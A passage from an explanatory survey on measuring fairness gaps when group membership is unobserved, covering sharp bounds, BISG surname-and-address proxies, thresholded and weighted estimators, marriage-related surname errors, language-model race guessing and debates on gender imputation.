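The upper limit holds because approved members of group a can't outnumber the group's members or the total approvals. The lower limit holds because two shares of the same population must overlap if they add up to more than 100%. If 70% of people belong to group a and 73% of people get a loan, at least 43% must be group members who get a loan.

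The same formula gives between 0 and 27 approved members of group a in the low-income area. Group a therefore has between 43 and 97 approvals across both areas, and group b has the rest of the 100. Each group has 100 members, so these counts are also percentages, and the gap lies between 43 − 57 = −14 points and 97 − 3 = +94 points.

| Possible decisions | High income: approved in a, b | Low income: approved in a, b | Gap |
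|---|---|---|---|
| The actual ones | 49, 24 | 6, 21 | +10 |
| No gap | 46, 27 | 4, 23 | 0 |
| Every member of b before any of a | 43, 30 | 0, 27 | −14 |
| Every member of a before any of b | 70, 3 | 27, 0 | +94 |

The auditor would have the same two datasets in all four rows. The extremes occur if, within each neighbourhood, the lender approves everyone in one group before anyone in the other.

For any number of neighbourhoods or surnames, with E for the average over all applicants, the bounds are

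highest gap = E[min{P(A = a | Z), P(Ŷ = 1 | Z)}] / P(A = a) − E[max{0, P(A = b | Z) + P(Ŷ = 1 | Z) − 1}] / P(A = b)

lowest gap = E[max{0, P(A = a | Z) + P(Ŷ = 1 | Z) − 1}] / P(A = a) − E[min{P(A = b | Z), P(Ŷ = 1 | Z)}] / P(A = b)

Kallus and colleagues prove that these bounds are sharp, meaning that the two datasets are consistent with every gap within the bounds and with none outside them.

### How good would the proxies have to be?

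In the high-income area, k can vary by 27, which is the smallest of the four totals in the table. This is true in general, and it gives a simple formula for the distance between the bounds:

width = E[min{P(A = a | Z), P(A = b | Z), P(Ŷ = 1 | Z), P(Ŷ = 0 | Z)}] × [1 / P(A = a) + 1 / P(A = b)]

In the example, the width is 0.27 × 4, or 108 points. For the width to fall to 10 points with two groups of equal size, the smallest of the four shares would have to average 2.5%. One way to achieve this is for every neighbourhood to be 97.5% one group. If b makes up a tenth of applicants, the smallest share would have to average 0.9% for the same width.

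Kallus and colleagues prove that the gap can be computed exactly only if, at every value of the proxies Z, either everyone belongs to the same group or everyone gets the same decision. Otherwise, at least two different gaps fit the data. They prove a similar result for equal opportunity and equalized odds, where the proxies have to perfectly predict either the group or both the decision and the outcome.

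Proxies that predict the decision can be as useful as proxies that predict the group. Chen and colleagues also describe a lender that approves everyone in the high-income area and nobody in the low-income one. With 70 members of a and 30 of b in the high-income area, the gap must be 40 points, even though the auditor doesn't know any individual's group. More generally, if Z includes everything the decision depends on, the demographic parity gap is identifiable. But the second dataset has to record all those things alongside A, and a census usually doesn't.

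### Replacing better proxies with an assumption

The gap is also identifiable if we assume that Ŷ and Y are independent of A given Z. People with the same proxies then have the same chance of approval whatever their group, and each cell of the table is the product of its row share and column share. In the example, members of a would receive 70% of the approvals in the high-income area and 30% in the low-income area, or 59.2 in total. This gives a gap of 18.4 points, while the true gap is 10.

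Analysts who turn proxies into a single estimate of the gap often assume that the proxies capture every way in which race and the decision are related. Kallus and colleagues consider this too unrealistic in practice, because a surname and an address are unlikely to capture all of the relationship between race and lending decisions. McCartan and colleagues agree that the assumption is often not credible, though they find it more plausible for a manager who reviews job applications on paper. A more basic problem for an audit is that the assumption rules out in advance that a lender treats neighbours differently because of their race, which is one of the main things an auditor might want to find out.

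McCartan and colleagues propose a different assumption: among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other observed characteristics, surname is unrelated to the outcome. The lender may then treat races differently, so long as it doesn't treat a white Smith differently from a white Jones who is otherwise similar. This can supply the missing equation. Suppose that in the high-income area 90% of people with one surname belong to a, and the lender approves 71% of them. Of those with another surname, 20% belong to a, and it approves 78%. Writing pₐ and p_b for the two groups' approval rates in that area,

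0.9·pₐ + 0.1·p_b = 71%

0.2·pₐ + 0.8·p_b = 78%

The only solution is pₐ = 70% and p_b = 80%. The method fails if people discriminate by name, and it can also fail if the racial categories are too coarse. Among Asian Americans, for example, people called Gupta are likely to have higher incomes than average, so their surname may predict whether they get a loan even after one accounts for race. Neither dataset has the information needed to test the assumption directly.

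### Mortgages: county and income as proxies

Kallus and colleagues tested their bounds on HMDA mortgage records from 2011 and 2012, which let them compare the bounds with the true gap. They included white, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes of up to $100,000. They used a random 0.1% of these records (14,903 applications) as the lender's file and the full set as the source of information on race.

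The proxies were county, income, or both. The public records contain no surnames, so the test could not include Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a standard method that uses census data to estimate probabilities of race from surname and address. The records also don't show who later defaulted, so the test could assess only demographic parity.

Kallus and colleagues bounded the gap between each racial group's approval rate and that of the other two groups combined. Every interval contained the true gap, but the intervals were fairly wide and all included zero. County predicted race better than income did, and adding income to county barely narrowed the bounds. None of the proxies predicted the lender's decision well. Sampling error was small, so a larger sample would not have changed these findings.

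Kallus and colleagues also tried adding an assumption they call smoothness, which is that among applicants who received the same decision, the racial mix does not change abruptly between similar incomes. With income as the only proxy, this ruled out any substantial advantage for Black applicants over white ones. It did not settle how large an advantage white applicants might have, or whether lenders favoured white applicants over Asian and Pacific Islander ones or the reverse. They had set the strictest limit on abrupt changes that the data permitted, so a more cautious version of the assumption would have ruled out less.

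### Warfarin: genes as proxies

Their other study, on warfarin dosing, had much better proxies. Warfarin is a widely used drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose varies greatly between patients, and a wrong one can be dangerous. The dataset covers 5,700 patients, including 4,891 white, Black and Asian patients whose doctors had found the right dose by adjusting it over several weeks. Y = 1 means a patient needs more than 35 mg a week, and Ŷ = 1 means an algorithm recommends more than 35 mg. The algorithm was a linear regression on the patients' other characteristics.

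Kallus and colleagues randomly split the patients in half, then hid race in one half and the doses in the other. They then bounded the equal opportunity gap, which here is the difference between groups in how often patients who need a high dose are recommended one.

Equal opportunity takes an extra step, because the auditor doesn't know how many people in each group have Y = 1. To find the highest possible rate for a group, one assigns it as many people as possible with Y = 1 and Ŷ = 1, and as few as possible with Y = 1 and Ŷ = 0:

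highest rate = most with Y = 1 and Ŷ = 1 / (most with Y = 1 and Ŷ = 1 + fewest with Y = 1 and Ŷ = 0)

The lowest rate reverses "most" and "fewest". The Fréchet–Hoeffding limits supply all these counts.

The proxies were variants of two genes (CYP2C9 and VKORC1), the patient's other medications, or both. With the genes alone, the bounds were narrow enough to show that the algorithm recommended high doses less often to Asian patients who needed them than to other patients who did. With genes and medications together, the bounds also showed, at the 95% confidence level, that the algorithm recommended high doses more often to Black patients who needed them than to other patients who did. In a direct comparison of white and Black patients, the sign of the gap remained unclear with every choice of proxies.

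The genes work so well because their variants differ in frequency between races and strongly affect the dose a patient needs. They were also among the inputs to the dosing algorithm, which makes Ŷ easier to predict from Z. A lender is unlikely to have anything comparable. The warfarin result shows that bounds can settle a question without anyone's race on file, but it doesn't show how well they would perform in credit or hiring.

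### Faster bounds and other kinds of split data

With three or more groups, there are several gaps to bound at once, and their possible values are linked because a high approval rate for one group leaves fewer approvals for the others. Kallus and colleagues trace the outline of the possible combinations of gaps by solving a separate optimisation problem for each of many directions.

Fan, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Identification in Moment Models with Incomplete Data*, found a shortcut for demographic parity using optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to match one distribution to another. The calculation extends the "every member of a before any of b" reasoning from the example. It lists the groups in some order, gives each county's approvals to everyone in the first group, then to the next, until they run out, and computes the resulting approval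 rates. Three groups can be listed in six orders, and the six resulting sets of rates include all the corners of a shape that contains every possible combination of rates.

On the HMDA data, Fan and colleagues obtained the same results as Kallus and colleagues in under 70 milliseconds rather than about 20 minutes. (Neither time includes estimating the probabilities of race and approval.) This speed makes it practical to recompute the bounds for many sets of proxies. Fan and colleagues also prove that adding a proxy can't widen the bounds, as long as both datasets record it.

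Fan and colleagues give a formula for the bounds on the equal opportunity gap between any two groups, however many groups there are. Kallus and colleagues' formula covered only populations with two groups. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier warfarin figures for three groups with the original method because it required too much computation. Their own algorithm handled the same data and ran more than twice as fast as a commercial solver. The new methods don't narrow the bounds, since the original bounds for demographic parity were already sharp.

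Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, consider a slightly different split. A bank uses a known model to decide on loans from savings (a feature X) and occupation (the proxy Z). Its own data show how savings and occupation are related, and a census shows how occupation and ethnicity are related. The auditor can compute the model's decision for any combination of savings and occupation, but doesn't know how much people of each ethnicity have saved.

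If all three variables are binary, there is again one free unknown for each value of Z, so two in total. Ramineni and colleagues try 100 values for each unknown, compute the gap for every combination that fits the data, and report the lowest, highest and average gaps. Finding only the lowest and highest gaps doesn't require this search, because the demographic parity gap changes linearly with each unknown, so they occur where both unknowns are at the ends of their ranges.

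Ramineni and colleagues simulated 25,000 scenarios, most of which had some mismatch between the two datasets. The bounds contained the true gap every time and were 57 points wide on average. The width hardly changed as the mismatch grew, though they suggest this may be because they used so few variables. A mismatch between a real bank's customers and the census could still put the true gap outside the bounds.

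Across all the scenarios, the average of the feasible gaps was off by a mean of only 0.2 points, but its errors had a standard deviation of 15 points. It is less useful than the small mean error suggests, because an auditor usually has one lender to assess and can't count on errors in opposite directions cancelling out.

Ramineni and colleagues also tested the assumption that the variables found only in the bank's data are independent of the protected attribute given the shared variables. They used it to estimate the ratio of the two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The estimate was almost exactly right on COMPAS, the dataset on reoffending, but off by 0.047 on Adult, the income dataset. An auditor who had only the split data could not have known whether the estimate was accurate.

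### Are the bounds too wide to use?

In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023) tested whether surnames give much narrower bounds than county or income. They used voter records from six southern states where voters report their race. They trained a model to predict who would vote, and used names and addresses to estimate each person's probability of being Black. These estimates were fairly good. In a random pair of one Black and one non-Black voter, the Black voter had the higher estimate 85% to 90% of the time.

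On samples of 150,000 people, the bounds of Kallus and colleagues always contained the true gap, but they consistently ran from about −50 to +50 points. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that these bounds have "limited utility even for directional estimates". Their own bounds, which also use the true race of 1% of the sample, were 3.8 times narrower on average.

Kallus and colleagues anticipated this complaint, arguing that wide bounds are still meaningful because they discourage people from drawing conclusions the data can't support. Their logic is right. The bounds are sharp, so anyone who reports a narrower range from the same two datasets has added an assumption, whether or not they mention it. Elzayn and colleagues' narrower bounds are consistent with this because they use additional data.

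But the objection is strong if an auditor reports only the bounds. The lender in the example approves members of a 10 points more often than members of b, yet it could truthfully tell a regulator that the data are consistent with no gap, or with one in favour of b. If regulators act only when the bounds exclude zero, lenders with uninformative proxies will rarely face action. The extremes are also hard to believe, as with partly recorded mortgage data. For the gap to be +94 points, the lender would have to refuse 27 of the 30 members of b in the high-income area while approving every member of a. Ramineni and colleagues acknowledge that many of the possibilities they count may be unrealistic.

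Even wide bounds can show whether a ratio falls below a threshold when the exact ratio is unknown. In the Adult data, Ramineni and colleagues found that every feasible ratio of women's rate of favourable predictions to men's was below 0.8, the level below which American employment regulators may suspect discrimination.

Where the bounds alone can't answer the question, an auditor can turn to sensitivity analysis. In the two-neighbourhood example, let d be the difference in approval rates between members of a and b who live in the same neighbourhood, averaged over the two neighbourhoods. The data then imply

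gap = 18.4 points + 0.84·d

Setting d = 0 gives the estimate that assumes independence, and the true value, d = −10 points, gives the true gap of 10. If the auditor assumes that d is between −20 and +20 points, the bounds on the gap narrow from −14 and +94 to 1.6 and 35.2. The overall gap favours a unless the lender approves members of b at least 22 points more often than their neighbours in a. Neither dataset shows whether it does, but this question is much narrower than the original. The auditor could investigate it by finding out the true group of some applicants in each neighbourhood.

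## What goes wrong when group membership is guessed from names and addresses?

Regulators and researchers usually want a single figure for the gap and rarely report bounds, so they estimate each person's group from the proxies and compute the gap from those estimates. In the United States, the standard tool for race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers first developed to study health care. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) explains that financial institutions often use surnames and addresses in this way to check non-mortgage loans for discrimination.

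### From a surname and an address to a probability

BISG begins with the surname. The Census Bureau publishes the racial mix of every surname that at least 100 people hold, which came to about 160,000 names in the 2010 list, according to *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*. BISG then adjusts that mix for where the person lives. If s is the surname and g the area, so that Z consists of both, Bayes's rule gives

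P(A = a | s, g) = P(A = a | s) · P(g | A = a) / [P(A = a | s) · P(g | A = a) + P(A = b | s) · P(g | A = b)]

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group a and 40% to group b. An applicant with this surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's members of a and 4 in 10,000 of its members of b. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for a and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for b (the ten-thousandths cancel). The probability that the applicant belongs to a is therefore 0.6/(0.6 + 1.6), or about 27%, so adding the address changes the more likely group from a to b.

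With more groups, the denominator has one term for each group. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which concerns LinkedIn's members, gives the example of a person with the surname Diaz in ZIP code 90403. BISG gives this person an 81% probability of being Hispanic and a 13% probability of being white. A variant called BIFSG also uses first names.

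Multiplying the two terms is correct only if surname and location are independent given race:

P(g | A, s) = P(g | A)

In the example, BISG assumes that members of b with this surname are as likely to live in the neighbourhood as other members of b. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, consider this assumption often implausible, since people may live near relatives who share their surname. The census list is also incomplete. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that it leaves out many minority surnames because too few people have them. For people with those names, BISG can use only the neighbourhood.

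Even so, BISG usually guesses a person's race correctly. *STRATA* (2025) reports an error rate of 15.1% on Florida voters, who state their race when they register.

### The Ally Bank case

In December 2013 the CFPB and the Department of Justice took action against Ally, a major car-loan lender, for discriminatory loan pricing. Ally paid $98 million, including $80 million for borrowers. The CFPB had used BISG to estimate borrowers' race. Similar cases against other car lenders followed from 2014 to 2016.

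The House Committee on Financial Services criticized the method in three staff reports between 2015 and 2017, the first with "Junk Science" in its title. Two studies of mortgage data, where race is recorded, gave the critics some support by finding that analyses using BISG overstated racial gaps. But nobody knew why this happened or whether to expect it in every case. Chen and colleagues set out to answer both questions.

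### Two ways to compute the gap

The auditors in those studies used what Chen and colleagues call the thresholded estimator. The auditor picks a cut-off q of at least 0.5 and gives each person a guessed group Â:

- Â = a if P(A = a | Z) > q
- Â = b if P(A = b | Z) > q
- otherwise, no group, and the auditor drops the person

The estimated gap is the approval rate of people with Â = a minus that of people with Â = b.

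Chen and colleagues propose a weighted estimator instead, which counts everyone in both groups in proportion to the probabilities. For group u, which is either a or b,

weighted approval rate = Σ P(A = u | Zᵢ) · Ŷᵢ / Σ P(A = u | Zᵢ)

where the sums run over all applicants i.

The lender from the previous section serves two neighbourhoods. Group a makes up 70% of the high-income area, where the lender approves 73 of 100 applicants, and 30% of the low-income area, where it approves 27 of 100. If the auditor uses neighbourhood as the only proxy, with a cut-off of 0.5, they label everyone in the high-income area as a and everyone in the low-income area as b.

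| Method | Approval rate, a | Approval rate, b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True groups | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Thresholded, cut-off 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| Weighted | 59.2% | 40.8% | 18.4 points |

Both estimators exaggerate the gap, and the thresholded one more than quadruples it. (With a cut-off of 0.7 or higher, the auditor could not label anyone.)

### Where the errors come from

The thresholded estimator mislabels 60 of the 200 applicants. It puts 30 members of b from the high-income area into group a, and 30 members of a from the low-income area into group b. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting error. With two groups, it simplifies to

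error in a's rate = (share of people labelled a who belong to b) × D₁ − (share of a's members not labelled a) × D₂

D₁ is the approval rate of members of group b labelled a minus the approval rate of members of group a labelled a, so it compares the two groups within the same kind of place. D₂ is the approval rate of members of group a whom the auditor did not label a minus the approval rate of those labelled a, so it compares members of one group across different places.

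In the example, D₁ is 80% − 70% = 10 points, because the lender favours members of b over their neighbours. D₂ is 20% − 70% = −50 points, because members of a do much worse in the low-income area. The error in a's rate is 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 18 points. The error in b's rate is the same size in the opposite direction, so the gap between the two rates is off by 36 points. Differences between neighbourhoods account for 30 of those points, and differences within neighbourhoods for 6.

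The auditor counts every approval in the richer area as an approval for group a, including those that went to members of b, and every refusal in the poorer area as a refusal for group b. The auditor therefore measures the gap between two neighbourhoods rather than between the two groups.

The weighted estimator avoids most of this by splitting each neighbourhood's approvals in proportion to population, which is how the previous section arrived at 18.4 points. Its error depends only on how differently the lender treats neighbours from the two groups:

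error in group u's rate = −E[Cov(1{A = u}, Ŷ | Z)] / P(A = u)

Here 1{A = u} equals 1 for members of u and 0 for everyone else. The covariance is positive if, among people with the same proxies, members of u are approved more often than others. In the high-income area, 49% of applicants belong to a and are approved. If group and decision were unrelated there, the figure would be 0.70 × 0.73 = 51.1%, so the covariance is −0.021. It is also −0.021 in the low-income area. Dividing by a's share of the population, which is one half, and reversing the sign gives an error of +4.2 points in a's rate. The error in b's rate is −4.2 points, so the weighted estimate exceeds the true gap by 8.4 points.

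If the lender instead favoured members of a by 10 points within each neighbourhood, with the same total approvals, the true gap would be 26.8 points, but the weighted estimate would still be 18.4. This is a problem for a regulator, because the weighted estimator understates the gap precisely when the lender treats members of b worse than their neighbours in a.

If neighbours from both groups have the same chance of approval, the weighted estimator is right, but the thresholded estimator can still be badly wrong. For the lender that approves everyone in the high-income area and nobody in the low-income area, the true gap is 40 points. The weighted estimator gives 40, and the thresholded estimator gives 100.

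### The test on mortgage records

Chen and colleagues tried both estimators on about 17 million HMDA mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The data had no surnames, so they estimated each applicant's race from location alone, using the racial mix of adults in the applicant's census tract, a small area for which the census publishes figures.

The thresholded estimator overstated how far approval rates for Black and Hispanic applicants fell below the rate for white applicants, because its estimates for Black and Hispanic applicants were too low while its estimate for white applicants was about right. The weighted estimator understated both gaps.

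These errors have different causes. Black and Hispanic applicants in tracts where their own group predominated had lower approval rates than those living elsewhere. Thresholding mainly labels people in those tracts as Black or Hispanic, so it makes each group's overall approval rate look lower than it was. Within most tracts, white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. This made the weighted estimates of the disparity too low. It also lowered the thresholded estimates, but not by enough to cancel the effect of differences between tracts.

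When Chen and colleagues raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of applicants without a label rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the overstatement grew. Keeping only the confident guesses from addresses selects people who live in segregated neighbourhoods. A low cut-off isn't dependable either. It did better on these data because two opposing errors happened to offset each other more closely, and an auditor without the true groups can't tell whether they would elsewhere.

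The pattern was different for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who tend to live in more mixed areas. For them, the thresholded estimator could err in either direction, and the weighted estimates were only slightly too low. Chen and colleagues expect that the overstatement others found with BISG has largely the same cause, since BISG also relies on location. The complaint against the CFPB is therefore partly right, because guessing race from the same records can overstate or understate a gap, depending on how the auditor uses the probabilities.

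### Why accurate guesses can give an inaccurate gap

Even when most guesses are correct, the measured gap can be wrong by an amount that depends on who is mislabelled. The lender in the earlier example approves 300 of 500 applicants in group a and 200 of 500 in group b, a gap of 20 points. Suppose an auditor mistakes 50 members of b for members of a and labels everyone else correctly, so that 95% of the labels are right. If the lender approved all 50, the measured rates are 350/550 and 150/450, and the gap is 30.3 points. If it refused all 50, the rates are 300/550 and 200/450, and the gap is 10.1 points.

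The people whom Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) misclassifies differ systematically from the rest of their group. *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* (2023) shows that BISG is most likely to mistake members of minorities for white if they live in wealthy, highly educated and politically active areas. In a lending audit, these are probably the minority applicants most likely to be approved, so leaving them out of their group makes the approval gap between white and minority applicants look bigger.

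Xin and colleagues measured how guessing race changes estimates of racial gaps in car insurance premiums in North Carolina, where voters state their race when they register. They gave each of about 1.85 million voters the average premium for a standard driver of that voter's age, sex and ZIP code. They compared the gaps calculated from recorded race with those calculated from the most likely race under BIFSG, a method that estimates race from names and addresses. BIFSG labelled 81% of voters correctly, but it labelled 32% of Black voters as white.

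| Group | Monthly premium above that of white voters, recorded race | The same, guessed race | The same, if errors were unrelated to premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.77 | $1.68 |
| Black | $2.66 | $3.42 | $1.71 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $3.32 | $2.52 |

The last column shows the effect of mixing alone, assuming the mislabelled voters were typical of their true groups. Every gap would then have shrunk, because white voters have the lowest premiums and lower the average of any other group they are placed in. Instead, the gap for Black voters grew by 29%, probably because the Black voters labelled white lived in cheaper ZIP codes than other Black voters. Part of this overstatement remained after Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment. The adjusted gap was $2.27 with guessed race and $1.74 with recorded race. For Asian and Hispanic voters,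 the adjusted gaps were nearly the same with either measure.

Location matters more in this exercise than it would for a real insurer's quotes, because the exercise assigns the same premium to any two voters of the same age and sex in one ZIP code. The question is still practical, since Colorado's draft rules for testing insurers and New York's guidance to them both allow for inferring race from proxies.

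Guessed labels can also shrink a gap. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, consider a single place and an auditor who knows the exact probability of each group for every name there. The auditor gives each person the likeliest group. If surnames are unrelated to the decision among people of the same race in that place, then

measured gap = true gap × [1 − P(A = b | Â = a) − P(A = a | Â = b)]

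If 10% of the people labelled a and 25% of those labelled b belong to the other group, a 20-point gap between the groups is measured as 13 points. Even the best labels that names allow understate the gap within each place, but differences between places can make the overall gap look too large. Both errors occur in practice. *STRATA* cites research by Greenwald and colleagues (2024) on small-business lending, in which errors in guessed race distorted the measured approval gap by up to 43%. Xin and colleagues list the same research among cases where the gap was understated.

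Labelling each person with their most likely group also miscounts the groups. If b makes up a tenth of every neighbourhood and surnames reveal little, a is the most likely group for everybody and the auditor finds no members of b. Using BISG on Florida's voter file, Chasalow and colleagues found that choosing the most likely race overstated the white share of voters by 5.8 percentage points, while averaging the probabilities understated it by 1.4. Dong, Schein and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction*, found that labels of this kind from a prominent seller of voter data undercounted Black voters in North Carolina by 28.2 percentage points. That figure is evidently a share of Black voters, since they make up less than 28% of the electorate.

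A model that classifies individuals more accurately may not estimate group totals more accurately. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) describes machine learning models trained on over 26 million voter records. They were consistently better than BISG at classifying individuals in states they had not been trained on, but only about as good as BISG at estimating the racial make-up of voting precincts.

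Researchers still defend their labels by citing individual accuracy. *Trends in medical debt in the United States*, which covers 2016 to 2022, uses a credit bureau's BISG estimates to assign each borrower to the most likely racial group, and cites concordance statistics of 0.93 to 0.95. A concordance statistic is the chance that a random member of a group gets a higher probability for that group than a random non-member does. These scores are good, but they don't show whether misclassified borrowers have more medical debt than the rest.

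The usual margin of error does not reveal the problem either. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) finds that uncertainty in BISG's probabilities adds almost nothing to the standard error of an estimated gap between groups, because the probabilities come from full census counts. The main error is probably bias, which a larger sample does not reduce.

### Married women's surnames

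McCartan and colleagues' BIRDiE method corrects these biases if surnames are unrelated to the outcome among otherwise similar people of the same race. Marriage is another reason to doubt this assumption. Most married American women take their husband's surname, so if he is of another race, the name is evidence of his race and not hers.

*Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) studied more than 38 million voters in six southern states that record race. BIFSG correctly identified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but only 79.0% of Hispanic women. Among Hispanic voters, the gap between men and women was 2.5 percentage points at ages 18 to 25 and 9.7 points at ages 36 to 50, by which time many more women have married.

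North Carolina's old voter files allow a more direct test, because they show the surnames women used before changing them. Among Hispanic women who now shared the surname of a partner of another race, BIFSG correctly classified 10.9% using their current surname and 50.6% using their earlier one. For Asian women, the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%. Using the earlier surname did not improve accuracy for women whose partner was of the same race.

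These mistakes matter more because the women differ from other women of their race. Among Asian women registered with one of the two main parties, 35.4% of those with a white partner were Democrats, compared with 51.9% of those with an Asian partner. BIFSG tends to count Asian women with white partners as white, so it overstates Asian women's support for the Democrats. Using BIRDiE, Dasanaike estimated a gap of 9.4 points between Asian women's and men's support for the Democrats, when the true gap was 5.2.

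When women take the surname of a husband of another race, the size of the error depends on how many do so, how much the surname lowers their estimated probability of belonging to their own race, and how different their outcomes are. For Asian women's party registration, Dasanaike predicts an error of 3.0 to 4.1 points in states such as Montana and Maine, which have few Asian women, many of them with husbands of another race. The predicted error in California is 0.9 points.

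Dasanaike's most effective correction uses a woman's maiden name where the records show it, and otherwise ignores any surname she shares with her partner. This cut the overstatement of the party gap from 4.2 points to 1.2, but made the estimated turnout gap between Black women and men less accurate because it discards informative surnames. An auditor comparing loan approvals by race and sex together faces the same problem, though the errors may not be the same size in credit as in voting.

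### Guessing race with language models

Language models can guess race from a full name without a census table. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) tested several models on 10,000 Florida voters, 2,500 from each of four racial groups, using each voter's name and county. Google's Gemini 3 Flash classified 83.8% of the voters correctly, compared with 68.2% for BISG. The difference was greatest for Black voters, with Gemini classifying 81.7% of them correctly and BISG 48.8%.

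The comparison somewhat favors the language model. Gemini was given first names, which BISG does not use, and with only surname and county its accuracy fell to 76.0%. Making the four groups equal in size also lowers BISG's accuracy, because its probabilities reflect the real population. On a sample of local officials, about 65% of whom were white, the scores were closer, at 90.4% and 84.5%.

In North Carolina, BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest ZIP codes and over 65% in the richest. Gemini's errors for Black voters showed no statistically significant relation to local income. If that holds elsewhere, using a language model would remove one of the main reasons guessed race exaggerates gaps. But for Hispanic voters, both methods made more mistakes in richer areas. Accuracy also varied from 75.7% to 81.3% with the wording of the prompt, which gives an auditor some room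 to choose the result.

In these tests each model returned a single label per person, so its answers have the same weaknesses as thresholded ones. Chasalow and colleagues instead use language models to list surnames typical of each group. A model's list of Asian surnames included Lee, although most Florida voters called Lee are white or Black. So they use the lists only to sort similar names into clusters, not to assign race directly. They then compare how common each cluster is in areas with different racial mixes, and from this infer how common it is within each race. The resulting estimates of racial gaps were nearly identical to those from BISG. The method is mainly useful in places without census tables of names, since it shares BISG's other problems. Surnames taken at marriage, for instance, cause errors in any method that relies on current names.

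### Is it acceptable to guess someone's gender?

Guessing a person's group can be objectionable even when the guess is accurate. Researchers have raised this objection most strongly about gender. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, argue that people have confused whether a prediction is legitimate, meaning that it deserves social authority, with whether a measurement is valid, meaning that it captures what it is supposed to. They count a prediction as illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. By imputation they mean predicting gender only to audit or describe an existing process, and drawing conclusions only about groups or structures.

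Critics have several reasons for rejecting gender inference. Keyes (2018) calls a trans-inclusive system for defining people's gender without their consent "a contradiction in terms", and warns that someone could use such systems to police bathrooms. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) show that facial analysis software reduces gender to outward presentation. Gautam and colleagues (2024) consider it unacceptable to infer real people's gender from their names. They also doubt the results, because names do not match genders exactly and researchers often confuse sex assigned at birth with identity or appearance.

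Dong and Wang agree that even a correct prediction of someone's gender does some harm, because it presupposes that outsiders can establish a person's gender and reinforces the norms and categories it relies on. But they deny that this makes every measurement using such predictions worthless.

Their argument depends on a distinction by the writer Julia Serano. Traditional sexism targets women and femininity, while oppositional sexism targets people who depart from gender norms, including transgender and nonbinary people. A recruiter who marks down women's résumés is reacting to the gender that each name suggests. An audit of this discrimination should therefore use perceived gender as the protected attribute A, and the candidate's own identity is less relevant. An auditor could ask recruiters what gender they associate with each name, but could learn little from the same data about how employers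 treat nonbinary candidates, because the categories leave them out.

Self-reported data are not always a better choice than guessed data. Dong and Wang consider self-reported gender valid for measuring wage differences but possibly less valid for measuring discrimination by online recruiters, who never see what candidates reported. Gender guessed from online photographs could capture how recruiters perceive candidates, but it is the wrong measure for wage differences.

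They do not think validity alone justifies the practice, and would allow it only where it helps against discrimination in ways that other reasonable means cannot. An auditor who can link the records to a source in which people state their gender should do that instead. For studies of screen time in films, they suggest identifying the actors and checking their biographies, which would probably be more accurate than classifying faces frame by frame. They object less to classifying people in AI-generated images, since there is no real person to misgender, though doing so still reinforces stereotypes about how men and women look.

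Dong and Wang focus on gender but think many of their arguments may apply to race. They describe the charge that the CFPB's estimates were statistically invalid as a weapon for companies and politicians who wanted to weaken anti-discrimination law. They may be right about the motives, but that doesn't settle whether the estimates were valid. The overstatement in those estimates was a real finding, and Chen and colleagues reproduced it with a simpler proxy.

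Dong and Wang recommend using a model's continuous scores instead of labels, which is essentially the weighted estimator. This removes the errors that come from assigning each person to one group, but not the error that comes from covariance between decision and group among people with the same proxy. Suppose half of recruiters think Alex is a man and half think Alex is a woman, and those who think Alex is a man are more likely to offer an interview. The weighted estimator would divide Alex's interviews equally between men and women and so understate the discrimination. The error would be small if most names clearly suggested one gender, which an auditor could check by asking the recruiters.

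## How much does a small sample with known attributes help?

The weighted estimator's error depends on how differently a lender treats neighbours from different groups. An organisation can't measure that difference from names and addresses alone, but it can with a labelled subset, which is a set of applicants whose true group is known. It might get one by surveying its users, as Elzayn and colleagues note that Meta has started to do, or by matching some of its records to a public source that lists race.

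If the labelled subset is a random sample, an auditor can ignore the proxies and compute the gap directly from the subset. With 1,500 people, a quarter of them in group b, the 95% margin of error is at most about 6 percentage points. With 150 people, it is about 18. But labelled subsets are often too small for this or unrepresentative. Elzayn and colleagues therefore use the labels for the easier task of finding out whether the proxy-based estimates are too high or too low.

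### Two estimates that can bracket the gap

Let w = P(A = a | Z), the probability of belonging to group a that an auditor computes from a person's proxies. The weighted estimator uses w to divide each person between the groups. The linear estimator instead fits a straight line to the decisions, with w on the horizontal axis, and takes its slope:

linear estimate = Cov(Ŷ, w) / Var(w)

The slope is the predicted difference in approval rates between people who certainly belong to a (w = 1) and people who certainly belong to b (w = 0).

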